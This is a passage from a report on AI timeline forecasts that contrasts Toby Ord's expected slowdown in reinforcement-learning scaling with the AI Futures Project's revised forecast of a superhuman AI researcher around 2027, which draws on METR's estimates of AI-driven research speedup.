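The proportional rule is probably too strict. Horizons started growing faster around 2024 while training compute kept growing at the same rate, so something else must have sped them up, most likely the move to reinforcement learning. The model also assumes that AI systems won't take over enough of the research to keep progress going without more compute. METR suspects that something like this has begun at Anthropic.

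### Forecasts of a slowdown

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who analyzed reinforcement learning's inefficiency for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onward. Early in 2026, he thought companies could still increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it equaled the compute for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore predicted only a bit of slowing in 2026. After that, more scaling would still help, but perhaps only half as much as before. New methods could change this, as reasoning did.

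Public data up to June 2026 don't show even the small slowdown that Ord expected for that year. But Ord had also said that time horizons might keep rising as companies spent more on each answer, and Ord's main prediction is about later years.

Epoch AI's analysis of lead times describes the same double effect as the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If longer construction slows the growth of compute, Epoch AI expects researchers to run fewer or smaller experiments, which would also make better methods harder to find.

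### Forecasts of acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved sharply in the other direction. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had changed their forecast dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also stopped relying on METR's time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let an AI replace a company's programmers. In a new update in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the contributors said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it.

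Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to:

> 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times

Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if AI's contribution was still only 1.2 in May.

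All of this depends heavily on one company's situation. With METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would have multiplied the pace by only 1.3. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

According to Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, but METR's view of those bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Earlier, in February, a simpler model by Thomas Kwa at METR projected 99% automation of AI research in around 2032.

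Dwarkesh Patel's reasons to expect a slowdown prompted the essay prize in the spring, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions that also includes many skeptics. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI research can speed itself up enough to outpace the slowdown in compute growth. Ord's forecast allows for little of this speedup, while the AI Futures Project's depends on it. Both forecasts include predictions for 2027, when the first models trained on the full Abilene site should also appear.
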